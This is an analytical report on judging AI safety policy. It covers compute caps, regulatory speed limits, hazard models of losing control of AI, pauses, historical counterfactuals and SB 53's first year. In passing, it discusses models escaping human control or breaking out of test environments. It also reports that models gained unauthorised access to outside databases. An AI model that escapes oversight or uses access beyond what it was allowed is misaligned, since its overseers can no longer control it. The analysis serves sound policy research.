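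Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the slower rate would continue. In that scenario, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI would reach them later, when compute is growing more slowly.

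A cap that held OpenAI to the growth in computing power it already expected would have no effect, but an evaluator who used the old trend as the baseline would conclude that the cap had delayed one-month tasks by four years.

### How good the evidence is

Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, so there was no slowdown to study. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for families of models that share the same algorithms but differ in size, and found two, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On a logarithmic plot of time horizon against compute, each family's points lay close to a straight line, and the slopes were similar, as the model predicts. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within families.

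This is limited evidence for a forecast to 2033. Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. The lines also level off for the largest models, which may mean that extra compute helps less and less. When they allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

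The trend has since sped up. On METR's updated set of tasks, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If compute growth didn't also speed up by about half, something else was driving progress, perhaps the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI links to a similar acceleration in several measures.

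Doublings of the time horizon are also not all equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that reasonable changes to the method moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At a 7-month doubling time, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by about eight months.

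Even a good forecast of the time horizon would not be a forecast of useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated time horizons at 80 percent reliability with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside the two companies. The extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

#### AI that does AI research

The most doubtful assumption is that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI models improve the algorithms behind their successors. When they also let staff affect algorithmic progress, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference was small because OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year.

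AI could make effective research labour grow much faster than that. In November 2026, METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this.

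Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck, though compute could still become one later. If he is right, the proportional rule is too simple. If compute grows fourfold a year and AI makes effective research labour grow tenfold, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by only about 28 percent, using the coefficients that Whitfill and colleagues used for staff.

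But AI systems that do research run on the same chips as other AI models, so a cap that slowed the arrival of better models would also slow the arrival of better AI researchers. If the cap halved the growth of research labour too, the slowdown would return to 50 percent.

### Whether caps would stop algorithmic advances

Barnett (2025) took a different approach in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which examines 36 past advances that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the main stage of training. For each advance, he estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

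Many of the 36 advances needed very little computing power. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, trained all its models on one machine with eight chips. Together, those chips had less than a tenth of the power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Nine of the advances took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed large machines. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

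Barnett then asked how many of the advances a cap would have blocked. Either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s per researcher or company would have allowed about half of them. He thinks this overstates the effect, because researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

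Barnett's count leaves out a lot of compute because it covers only the experiments that researchers published, not the failures before them or the later work to check that an idea still held at scale. His list also omits the secret methods of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all improvements made after pretraining. He gave each advance the same weight, so blocking half the list would be a large loss if that half included the important ones. Among advances that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical advance in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations, so a fixed cap would block more advances each year.

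#### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Barnett estimated how a cap on computing power would affect algorithmic progress, while Whitfill and colleagues estimated how it would affect AI capability, which also depends on the size of the training run. A cap could slow AI progress even if laboratories kept inventing better algorithms, because companies could not train larger models.

With λ/β at 0.95 in the equation for the time horizon, training compute and algorithms each account for about half of progress. If a rule halved compute growth but algorithms kept improving at their old rate, the time horizon would grow about 26 percent more slowly. The table applies each assumption to a rule that halves compute growth for 42 months.

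| Assumption | Slowdown in time horizon growth | Delay after 42 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main model of Whitfill and colleagues | 50% | 21 months |
| Human researchers also matter | 45% | 19 months |
| AI makes research labour grow tenfold a year, despite the cap | 28% | 12 months |
| Algorithms improve at their old rate | 26% | 11 months |

Part of the disagreement between the model and Barnett's list is real. In the model, a developer with a tenth of the experimental compute would eventually have algorithms about a ninth as good. Barnett's list suggests that researchers can lose far more compute than that and still make half of their discoveries. The difference may come from the failed experiments he could not count. Developers' internal records of experiments would help settle the question, but few companies would publish them.

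Barnett also studied a fixed ceiling on compute, while Whitfill and colleagues projected progress under slower compute growth. If compute stopped growing, the time horizon in their model would grow more and more slowly until its growth almost stopped. The data from 2019 to 2025 cannot support a prediction nearly that strong.

### Speed limits on a risky technology

None of these models includes a reason for slowing down. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) asked which rule a regulator should choose when nobody yet knows whether a technology is dangerous. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up the technology and can't reverse the decision. People learn about the danger by using the technology and by waiting.

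An invented example shows why a company might move too fast. A technology is worth $10 billion a year if it is safe and costs society $30 billion a year if it is dangerous, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now for two years is worth $4 billion on average. Waiting a year shows whether it is dangerous, and releasing it for the second year only if it is safe is worth $8 billion on average, so society should wait. But if the company bears only a third of the harm, releasing now is worth $12 billion to it, more than the $8 billion it would get by waiting.

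Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The company may know more than the regulator and scale up more slowly than the cap allows. This does no harm on average, because a company that gains more from success and suffers less from failure than society does will hold back only when society would also want it to.

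No other rule does better in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however far its interests differ from society's within the model. Of the rules with this guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumed that people learned only by developing the technology, and found that the best rule was a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

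The proofs concern the form of a rule and include no estimate of how much a speed limit for AI would cost or how much risk it would remove. A regulator would also have to know its own path, which depends on how bad it thinks the harm could be.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, quantifies this kind of problem by separating two sources of danger. State hazard is the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which accumulates with each advance, however long the advance takes.

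Suppose a model in use carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a month, and each new model adds a one-time 3 percent. A developer that trains four models in a year accumulates a hazard of 0.12 from use and 0.12 from the new models. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, so here it is 21 percent. If the developer spreads the same four models over two years, the hazard from use doubles to 0.24 and the probability rises to 30 percent. Slowing down helps only if the developer uses the extra time to make its models safer. If safety research halved both hazards over the two years, the probability would fall to 16 percent.

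Gan's formula includes all three elements:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and knowledge gained on one model keeps protecting its successors. The developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research.

#### The learning period

In Gan's scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. The danger falls in the 18 months between when AI can fully automate software engineering and when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A regulator wants to cap the hazard at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. It also wants to delay no milestone by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a foreign rival catch up.

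Under the policy Gan examines, the developer spends the first 12 months on safety research alone, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the developer needs only 12.5 percent of its compute to keep to that path, instead of 50 percent, and it puts the rest into safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes in the central case.

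Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is uneven, since they receive nothing for the first 30 months. Versions with smaller losses leave customers some compute. The risk estimates in the table assume that safety research is as productive as in the central case.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of five-year services | Loss of two-year services |
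|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 2% | 13% | All |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual share for safety | 9% | 4.7% | 51% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% of compute into safety | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

The main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent, and a guess that strict assessment of each company's risk would cut the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so Gan worked backwards from that guess. He treated the assessments as a year's pause and calculated that each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The fall from 75 to 8 percent therefore follows from one group's judgements and is not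 evidence that a learning period would work.

Other forecasters estimate a much lower risk. Gan cites one group that puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent and safety research worked equally well, the first learning policy would cut it to about 2 percent. The policy would cost customers the same but provide about a third of the benefit.

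The productivity of safety research matters even more. By the end of the period, a model without protection would have a state hazard 57 times the cap. At the central productivity, even a developer that used all its compute for safety would need 17 months to reduce the hazard to the cap. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the central case, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline. The learning period also depends on lessons from early models applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, safety research has to be more productive than in the central case.

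A monthly cap on risk can also permit a high total risk. Without exceeding the cap, three companies could each run a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe every month for 30 months, which adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The modelled policies lead to much less risk only because they stay well below the cap most of the time.

### How a pause can raise risk

A pause stops step hazard, the risk that comes with each advance in capability, but the models already in use remain dangerous. If safety researchers learn nothing during the pause, the extra months of exposure to those models add risk with no benefit. A developer that keeps buying chips during a pause can also advance faster when it ends.

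In the example of the four new models, suppose the developer pauses for a year and then has enough chips to train all four in six months. The existing models are in use for 18 months instead of 12, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 21 to 26 percent. If rushing also doubles the danger of each advance, because engineers have less time to test one model before training the next, the probability rises to 34 percent. People who worry about this call the accumulated chips a compute overhang.

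Gan's model is more favourable to early pauses, even when safety research achieves nothing. The first models in his scenario are much less dangerous than the last, so waiting a year at the start adds little state hazard. The developer then uses the accumulated chips to get through the most dangerous stages faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises that probability, because the models in use are already dangerous.

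This result assumes that the danger of an advance doesn't depend on its speed. If a hurried advance is more dangerous than a slow one, even an early pause could raise risk. No evidence yet shows which assumption is right for AI, so a researcher could get either answer by choosing the assumption that leads to it.

A pause agreed between rival countries also becomes harder to keep as compute accumulates. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan assumes that a follower country could catch up with a halted leader in 12 months if it secretly broke the agreement on the first day. After two years of chip purchases, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so inspections would have to become more intensive as the pause went on.

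A rule that paused training but allowed companies to keep buying chips could look more effective than it was. Evaluators who studied only the pause would find weaker models than in the baseline and might attribute the whole difference to the rule. To measure the rule's effect on progress or risk, they would have to continue the evaluation until developers had used the chips they accumulated.

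## Estimating disasters that did not happen

Gan had to base his estimates of catastrophic risk on forecasters' judgements because no AI catastrophe has happened. In principle, a researcher could check such estimates by counting the disasters that occur after a state passes a safety law, but rare disasters would take far too long to observe.

### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year without a law, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, so:

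chance of n quiet years in a row = 0.99ⁿ

If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none is 37 percent over 100 years and 13 percent over 200. Researchers usually reject a hypothesis when it gives what they observed less than a 5 percent chance. Rejecting a 1 percent yearly chance therefore takes 299 years without a disaster. Dividing 3 by the yearly chance gives a good approximation, in this case 300 years.

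Now suppose a law halves the risk to 0.5 percent a year. The chance of 300 years without a catastrophe is then 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22 percent. There is a 78 percent chance that at least one catastrophe will happen in that time and the test will fail to detect the law's benefit.

Shorter periods without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about whether a law worked. An evaluator might think it equally likely that a law halved a 1 percent annual risk of catastrophe and that it did nothing. After ten years without a catastrophe, she should put the chance that the law worked at 51 percent. A catastrophe in the first year would lower her estimate only to 33 percent, because one could still happen if the law worked.

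A period without a catastrophe can rule out very high risks. Five years without one are enough to reject a claim that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent a year. The eleven months since SB 53 took effect rule out only yearly risks above about 96 percent.

Engineers get around this problem by watching many similar machines at once, since a hundred factories provide 300 factory-years of evidence in three years. Seven AI developers would need about 43 years to provide as much. Their records would also be a poor substitute for repeated trials, because developers copy each other's methods and the models of 2030 will differ from those of 2026.

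Such a law may still have a large benefit. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, halving a 1 percent annual risk of it saves an average of 5,000 lives a year. But in 199 years out of 200, the record would look the same with or without the law, so a researcher needs a model of how the harm comes about to estimate the benefit.

### The world without the Montreal Protocol

The best example of such a model concerns the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) reports that the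 treaty has ended almost 99 percent of the production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals. They assumed that production of eleven of them grew by 3 percent a year from 1974, a cautious figure given that CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17 percent a year before then. By 2050 the simulated stratosphere contained 29.6 parts per billion of effective chlorine, a measure that also counts bromine, compared with 2.8 in a run based on the amended Montreal Protocol.

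The atmospheric model divided the air into 55 layers up to 80 kilometres high and tracked 35 gases. It also accounted for feedback from ozone loss. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing it cools the air, which changes the winds and the speed of the chemical reactions.

Newman and colleagues tested the model by giving it the chemical levels and sea temperatures recorded from 1950 to 2004 and comparing the simulated atmosphere with measurements. The match was good, although the model had slightly too much ozone and its Antarctic stratosphere was too cold. The model also reproduced the 0.8 percent yearly fall in chlorine that satellites had recorded. A simpler model with a different design gave nearly the same ozone losses after 2000.

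Without regulation, the world would have lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Shortly before 2040, the global average ozone level would have fallen below the threshold scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2065, fair-skinned people in the northern mid-latitudes would have burned in about 5 minutes at noon in midsummer, instead of 15.

The later figures are less reliable than the earlier ones because the simulation was checked against the past only for chlorine levels up to about 4 parts per billion, a small fraction of those it reached. Van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues (2013), in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, thought the simulated stratosphere ended up with too little ozone for the model to handle. They used a different atmospheric model and stopped at the chlorine level expected for 2030.

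#### From ozone to skin cancer

Van Dijk and colleagues ran their model once with the chlorine level of 2000 and once with the level projected for 2030 without the treaty. They turned each ozone map into a map of UV radiation, then used known relationships between UV dose and three types of skin cancer to calculate the number of cases. They estimated that the treaty would prevent two million cases a year by 2030, or 14 percent of the total.

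That figure could be too low because the comparison year, 2000, was close to the worst for ozone in the real world. It could also be too high because the calculation assumes that people would keep spending as much time in the sun. If a short walk caused sunburn, many people would cover up or stay indoors. They would avoid some cancers, but the count of cases leaves out the burden of living that way.

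American estimates cover a longer period. Willi and colleagues cite EPA modelling in which the treaty prevents about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States between 1990 and 2165. UCAR's *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits* reports an estimate of about 2.3 million from another model, which covers Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

#### What would have happened without the treaty

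The weakest input is the assumed growth in ozone-depleting chemicals, because it depends on what companies and governments would have done. Ozone loss in the simulation is roughly proportional to chlorine, so this assumption largely determines when the damage occurs. Chlorine in the stratosphere reaches 9 parts per billion in 2019 in the simulation by Newman and colleagues, in about 2002 in an earlier study that assumed faster growth, and in about 2030 in the projection that van Dijk and colleagues used.

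Newman and colleagues' scenario removes both the treaty and the early warning about CFCs. In reality, consumers began boycotting CFCs soon after Molina and Rowland spoke out, and the United States, Canada and some Nordic countries then banned most CFC spray cans. Cosmetic and household sprays had made up 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976, but Willi and colleagues report that growth in other uses offset the effect of the early bans.

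Economists have disagreed about whether countries would have cut emissions further on their own. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country following its own interests. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, replied that most of the emissions data behind this finding were imputed, and that the data showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations. His reply weakens the evidence for voluntary cuts but doesn't show how much countries would have cut on their own.

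Small voluntary cuts would not have been enough. A molecule of CFC-12, one of the main CFCs, lasts about a century in the atmosphere, so chlorine would have kept rising for decades even if production had stopped growing. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a 1996 study which projected that the skin cancer rate among white people in Europe and the United States would quadruple by 2100 with no treaty, and double under the 1987 treaty without its later amendments. To prevent that doubling, voluntary cuts would have had to go further than the ones governments first agreed to.

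A more realistic alternative may be a later treaty. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments would probably have responded to it eventually. The actual treaty's benefit would then be avoiding the damage from some years of delay, which would be much less than the 67 percent loss. The simulations therefore give a strong estimate of the benefit of giving up these chemicals, but a rougher estimate of the treaty's benefit.

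### The year 2000 computer bug

The ozone simulations could rely on well-tested chemistry, but nobody had a comparable model of the year 2000 (Y2K) bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Engineers worried about banks, power grids and any machine with a clock in one of its chips.

The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for the Y2K computer bug, according to a Commerce Department estimate in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* gives estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion for worldwide spending. Hundreds of problems followed, including late Medicare payments and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange, but none caused serious disruption.

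Countries that spent less than the United States on fixing the Year 2000 computer bug also reported few failures. Most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person. An evaluator who used them as an untreated comparison group would conclude that the American spending had achieved very little.

The strongest evidence for that conclusion comes from chips built into machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 lowered the prediction to 0.001 percent.

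The Senate committee thought the spending was justified and gave several reasons why the comparison with other countries was unfair. Some were spillovers, as countries that started late could use American tools and experience, and multinational companies had fixed their systems abroad. Many organisations also set their clocks back as a temporary repair, or had extra staff ready to run equipment by hand. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with failures.

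The failure counts were also unreliable. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

These explanations are plausible, but the committee had spent almost two years urging organisations to prepare, so it had a reason to find that the effort was worthwhile. It also knew little about what other countries had done. Its 1999 report *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* described how hard it was to get acceptable assessments from abroad. An evaluator can't compare prepared and unprepared countries without knowing which ones were prepared.

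Stephen Horn, who led the House of Representatives' oversight of Y2K, argued that companies listed on the stock market had also spent heavily and that their boards would not have let them waste the money, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). But regulators required companies to disclose how ready they were, and a company whose systems failed could expect lawsuits, so a board might sensibly pay for repairs that its software didn't need.

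Engineers had a better test available at the time. They could copy an unrepaired program, set its clock to January 1, 2000 and see what broke, which would show almost directly what would have happened without the repair. The chip tests worked in much the same way and lowered the estimate of the danger. Similar results for business software, sorted by how much damage each error would have done, could have settled much of the argument. But Slate found that no government, company or university had studied the question since the Senate committee's report, which did not look closely at whether the money was well spent.

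The available evidence suggests that both sides were partly right. The fear about chips was exaggerated, but some unrepaired software did fail, and repairing the most important systems was probably worth the cost. Suppose the first $50 billion of spending prevented $200 billion of damage and the next $50 billion prevented $10 billion. The programme would have paid for itself twice over, even though the second half lost $40 billion. The true cost was also less than $100 billion, because some companies replaced old computers that they would have replaced a few years later anyway.

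### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Preventing one disaster can make another kind of harm more common. After the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, Germany sped up the closure of its own reactors, and by 2023 it had closed all 17. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) uses hourly data on electricity generation to estimate that if the reactors had stayed open, Germany would have burned less coal, and the reduction in air pollution would have prevented 5,800 deaths and nearly 55,900 severe illnesses. Fossil fuels would have supplied 27 percent of Germany's electricity in 2023 instead of 47 percent.

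Any estimate of this kind depends on what else would have been different without the policy. If Germany had kept its reactors, it might have built wind and solar farms more slowly, and the reactors would have replaced less coal than a simple calculation assumes. Pineda and colleagues call the policy misguided, but a full comparison would weigh the deaths from coal against the risk of a nuclear accident, which the closures removed.

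Germany had no nuclear disaster during those years, but such disasters are so rare that this doesn't show whether the closures saved lives overall. A researcher can instead ask how dangerous the reactors had to be for the closures to have done so. If a severe accident would have killed 10,000 people, the closures would have had to prevent 0.58 accidents on average over the period, which is a very high rate for 17 reactors. If an accident would have killed 100,000, they would have had to prevent 0.058, or about a 6% chance of one accident. A full comparison would also include the cost of evacuating land and the risks that the reactors would have posed in later years.

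For this calculation, the researcher only has to judge whether the accident risk was above or below the break-even point. Engineers' estimates for a reactor design may be good enough for that.

### Building a similar model for AI

An estimate for an AI law would replace the atmospheric model with equations that turn developers' practices into a probability of catastrophe. The inputs would be safety testing, security and limits on who can use a model, instead of CFC production. In place of the chlorine level, the equations would calculate how much dangerous help people can actually get from AI models, or how many models could evade human control. The last step would convert attacks or escapes into deaths, as van Dijk and colleagues converted UV radiation into skin cancers.

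An invented example shows how such a model would work for cyberattacks. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year try to use AI to shut down a country's hospitals, and 10 percent of them are skilled enough to do it with AI's help. Developers' safeguards stop 80 percent of those groups, and the hospitals' defences stop 95 percent of the remaining attacks. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.02 a year. If a law raised the share that safeguards stop to 90 percent, the expected number would fall to 0.01.

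The law halves the risk whatever the other three numbers are, so a researcher could estimate the proportional effect by measuring safeguards alone. To estimate how many attacks the law prevents, she would need all four. If each could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were unrelated, the yearly risk could be from about 0.2 to 18 percent.

The benefit also depends on whether the attackers stay with the same developers. Suppose the stricter safeguards lead three of the 20 groups to switch to a model with no safeguards. The expected number of attacks rises to 0.0235 a year, higher than it would be without the law. This is the same problem as with the German coal plants, and a researcher who looked only at the regulated developers would miss the increase.

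Nobody has yet tested a model of this kind for AI catastrophes. Newman and colleagues tested theirs by giving it the real chemical records and checking whether it reproduced the real ozone layer. A similar test for AI would need records of how developers' safeguards have changed and how often people have got past them, and developers publish little of either. California's anonymised summaries of incident reports won't supply the missing data.

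A model of catastrophic risk is also harder to check against outcomes than a model of ozone loss. The ozone layer thins gradually and scientists can measure it every day, so they could see whether their model was right long before most of the damage happened. Nobody can measure a catastrophe that way before it happens. Precursor analysis estimates the risk of large failures from smaller, more frequent ones, but the link between the two is an assumption that also needs testing.

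Even a model that fitted the smaller incidents could fail for future AI systems. Chlorine reacts with ozone the same way with or without the treaty, but criminals change their methods when a developer blocks them. A new AI system may also have abilities that no earlier one had, in which case a researcher would have to extrapolate further beyond the evidence than Newman and colleagues did.

The risk of losing control of AI is the hardest to model. Chemists had measured ozone-destroying reactions in the laboratory before anyone simulated the world without the Montreal Protocol. Researchers have no comparable measurements of how much safety research or testing reduces the chance that a future model will escape control, so hazard models such as Gan's have to assume the size of the reduction.

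## Near misses and other early measures of safety

Engineers can estimate how likely a disaster is before one happens. A nuclear meltdown usually requires several failures at once, and each of those failures happens alone far more often. Engineers measure the common failures and multiply:

yearly chance of disaster = frequency of the initiating event × chance that the first barrier fails × chance that the second barrier fails × …

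A hypothetical reactor loses grid power once every 25 years on average. It has two emergency diesel generators and a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without electricity. Each of the three fails 1 time in 20 when needed. The chance of core damage is 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 5 in a million a year.

| What fails | How often, across 100 such reactors |
|---|---|
| Grid supply | 4 times a year |
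| Grid supply and the first generator | Once in 5 years |
| Grid supply and both generators | Once in 100 years |
| Grid supply, both generators and the pump | Once in 2,000 years |

Suppose a new maintenance rule halves the generators' failure rate. The risk to the core falls by three-quarters, because both generators have to fail to endanger it. If operators test all 200 generators every month, failed tests should drop from about 120 a year to about 60. An evaluator could see that drop within a year, without waiting for a meltdown.

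Multiplying the chances of failure gives the right risk only if each chance is estimated given the earlier failures. If one careless crew maintains both generators, the second might fail half the time when the first has failed, rather than one time in 20. The risk of losing both would then be ten times higher.

### How American regulators score near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started looking for accident precursors in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It calls an event a precursor if a few more failures could have led to core damage. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the main aim was to measure the combined risk from all operating plants, not the risk from each one.

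The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets out two ways to score events. If something happens that could start an accident, such as a loss of grid power, the score is the chance that core damage would have followed, given what had already failed. In the invented reactor, losing the grid scores 125 in a million, and losing the grid and a generator scores 2,500 in a million. If equipment is found broken but nothing else went wrong, the score is the extra risk of core damage over the time it was broken. A generator that was broken for 90 days before anyone noticed would add about 23 in a million.

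An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if its score is at least one in a thousand. The South Texas 1 reactor's loss of grid power in July 2024 had a score of 4 in a million.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a year of this work. Plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141, studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. They found a tenth, a generator failure at the Waterford plant, through an inspection, because the operator had not reported it.

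There were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began, and their rate showed no significant trend. Hunter concludes that the NRC's oversight remains effective. But the rate might have been just as flat with weaker oversight, and the report includes no estimate of what it would have been.

The test for a trend is also weak with so few events. At about seven precursors a year, the usual statistical test would miss a rise of 5 percent a year more than three times in four, even though such a rise would increase the rate by more than half over the decade. Failures of emergency generators did increase recently, accounting for 16 precursors in the last three years, which equals the highest three-year total on record.

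A count of events also gives a minor fault the same weight as a narrow escape. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, made up about 65 percent of the total risk. A year with one such event could be more dangerous than a year with ten small ones, so the NRC also publishes an index that adds up their risk scores.

The definition of a near miss can also change the count. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC nuclear safety 2012 report* counted 14 near misses in 2012, using the NRC's special inspections, which follow events that raise the chance of a meltdown at least tenfold. A broken generator makes a meltdown at the invented reactor 20 times as likely, so the failure would meet the tenfold test even if engineers repaired the generator within an hour. But that hour would add only about one in a hundred million to the risk of a meltdown, far too little for the failure to count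 as a precursor.

All the scores depend on a model of how each plant can fail. In a report on the industry's risk studies, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that these models covered damage to the reactor core but ignored the pools of used fuel, and that the NRC made plant owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculations. The NRC's advisory committee replied in 2000 that so many analysts had used the method that they were unlikely to have missed any major source of risk, though it accepted that completeness remained an issue. Counting precursors provides a partial check on the models, because a model that is wrong about how often equipment fails will also predict the wrong number of precursors.

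The NRC also has an interest in the results because it uses them to judge its own performance, with a target of zero significant precursors a year. This is a good reason for outsiders to check any event that scores just below the threshold, though it isn't evidence that analysts bias their scores.

### From a law to the harm it should prevent

A law on AI safety can reduce harm only through several steps:

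law → company practice → safeguards → incidents → harm

SB 53, for example, might lead a developer to test its models more carefully (practice). If the tests showed that a model could break out of its test environment, engineers might fix the weakness (safeguards). Fewer models would then escape (incidents), and a catastrophe would become less likely (harm). Researchers have measured something at every step except the last. No catastrophes have occurred, so counting them provides little evidence.

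The fullest account of SB 53's first year is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They describe SB 53 as a law meant to produce evidence. Legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so the law makes companies disclose what they know and lets officials check it. In the same year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent. They record what happened after the law but do not estimate what would have happened without it.

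If the purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence, an evaluator can ask whether officials and the public learned more about AI risks than they would have without the law. That is easier to study than whether the law made a catastrophe less likely. Any gain in knowledge would also be an effect of the law, even if no company had yet changed how it builds its models.

#### What companies promise

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Before the law took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies scored near zero on plans for finding risks that nobody has yet identified,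 and seven scored zero on internal audits.

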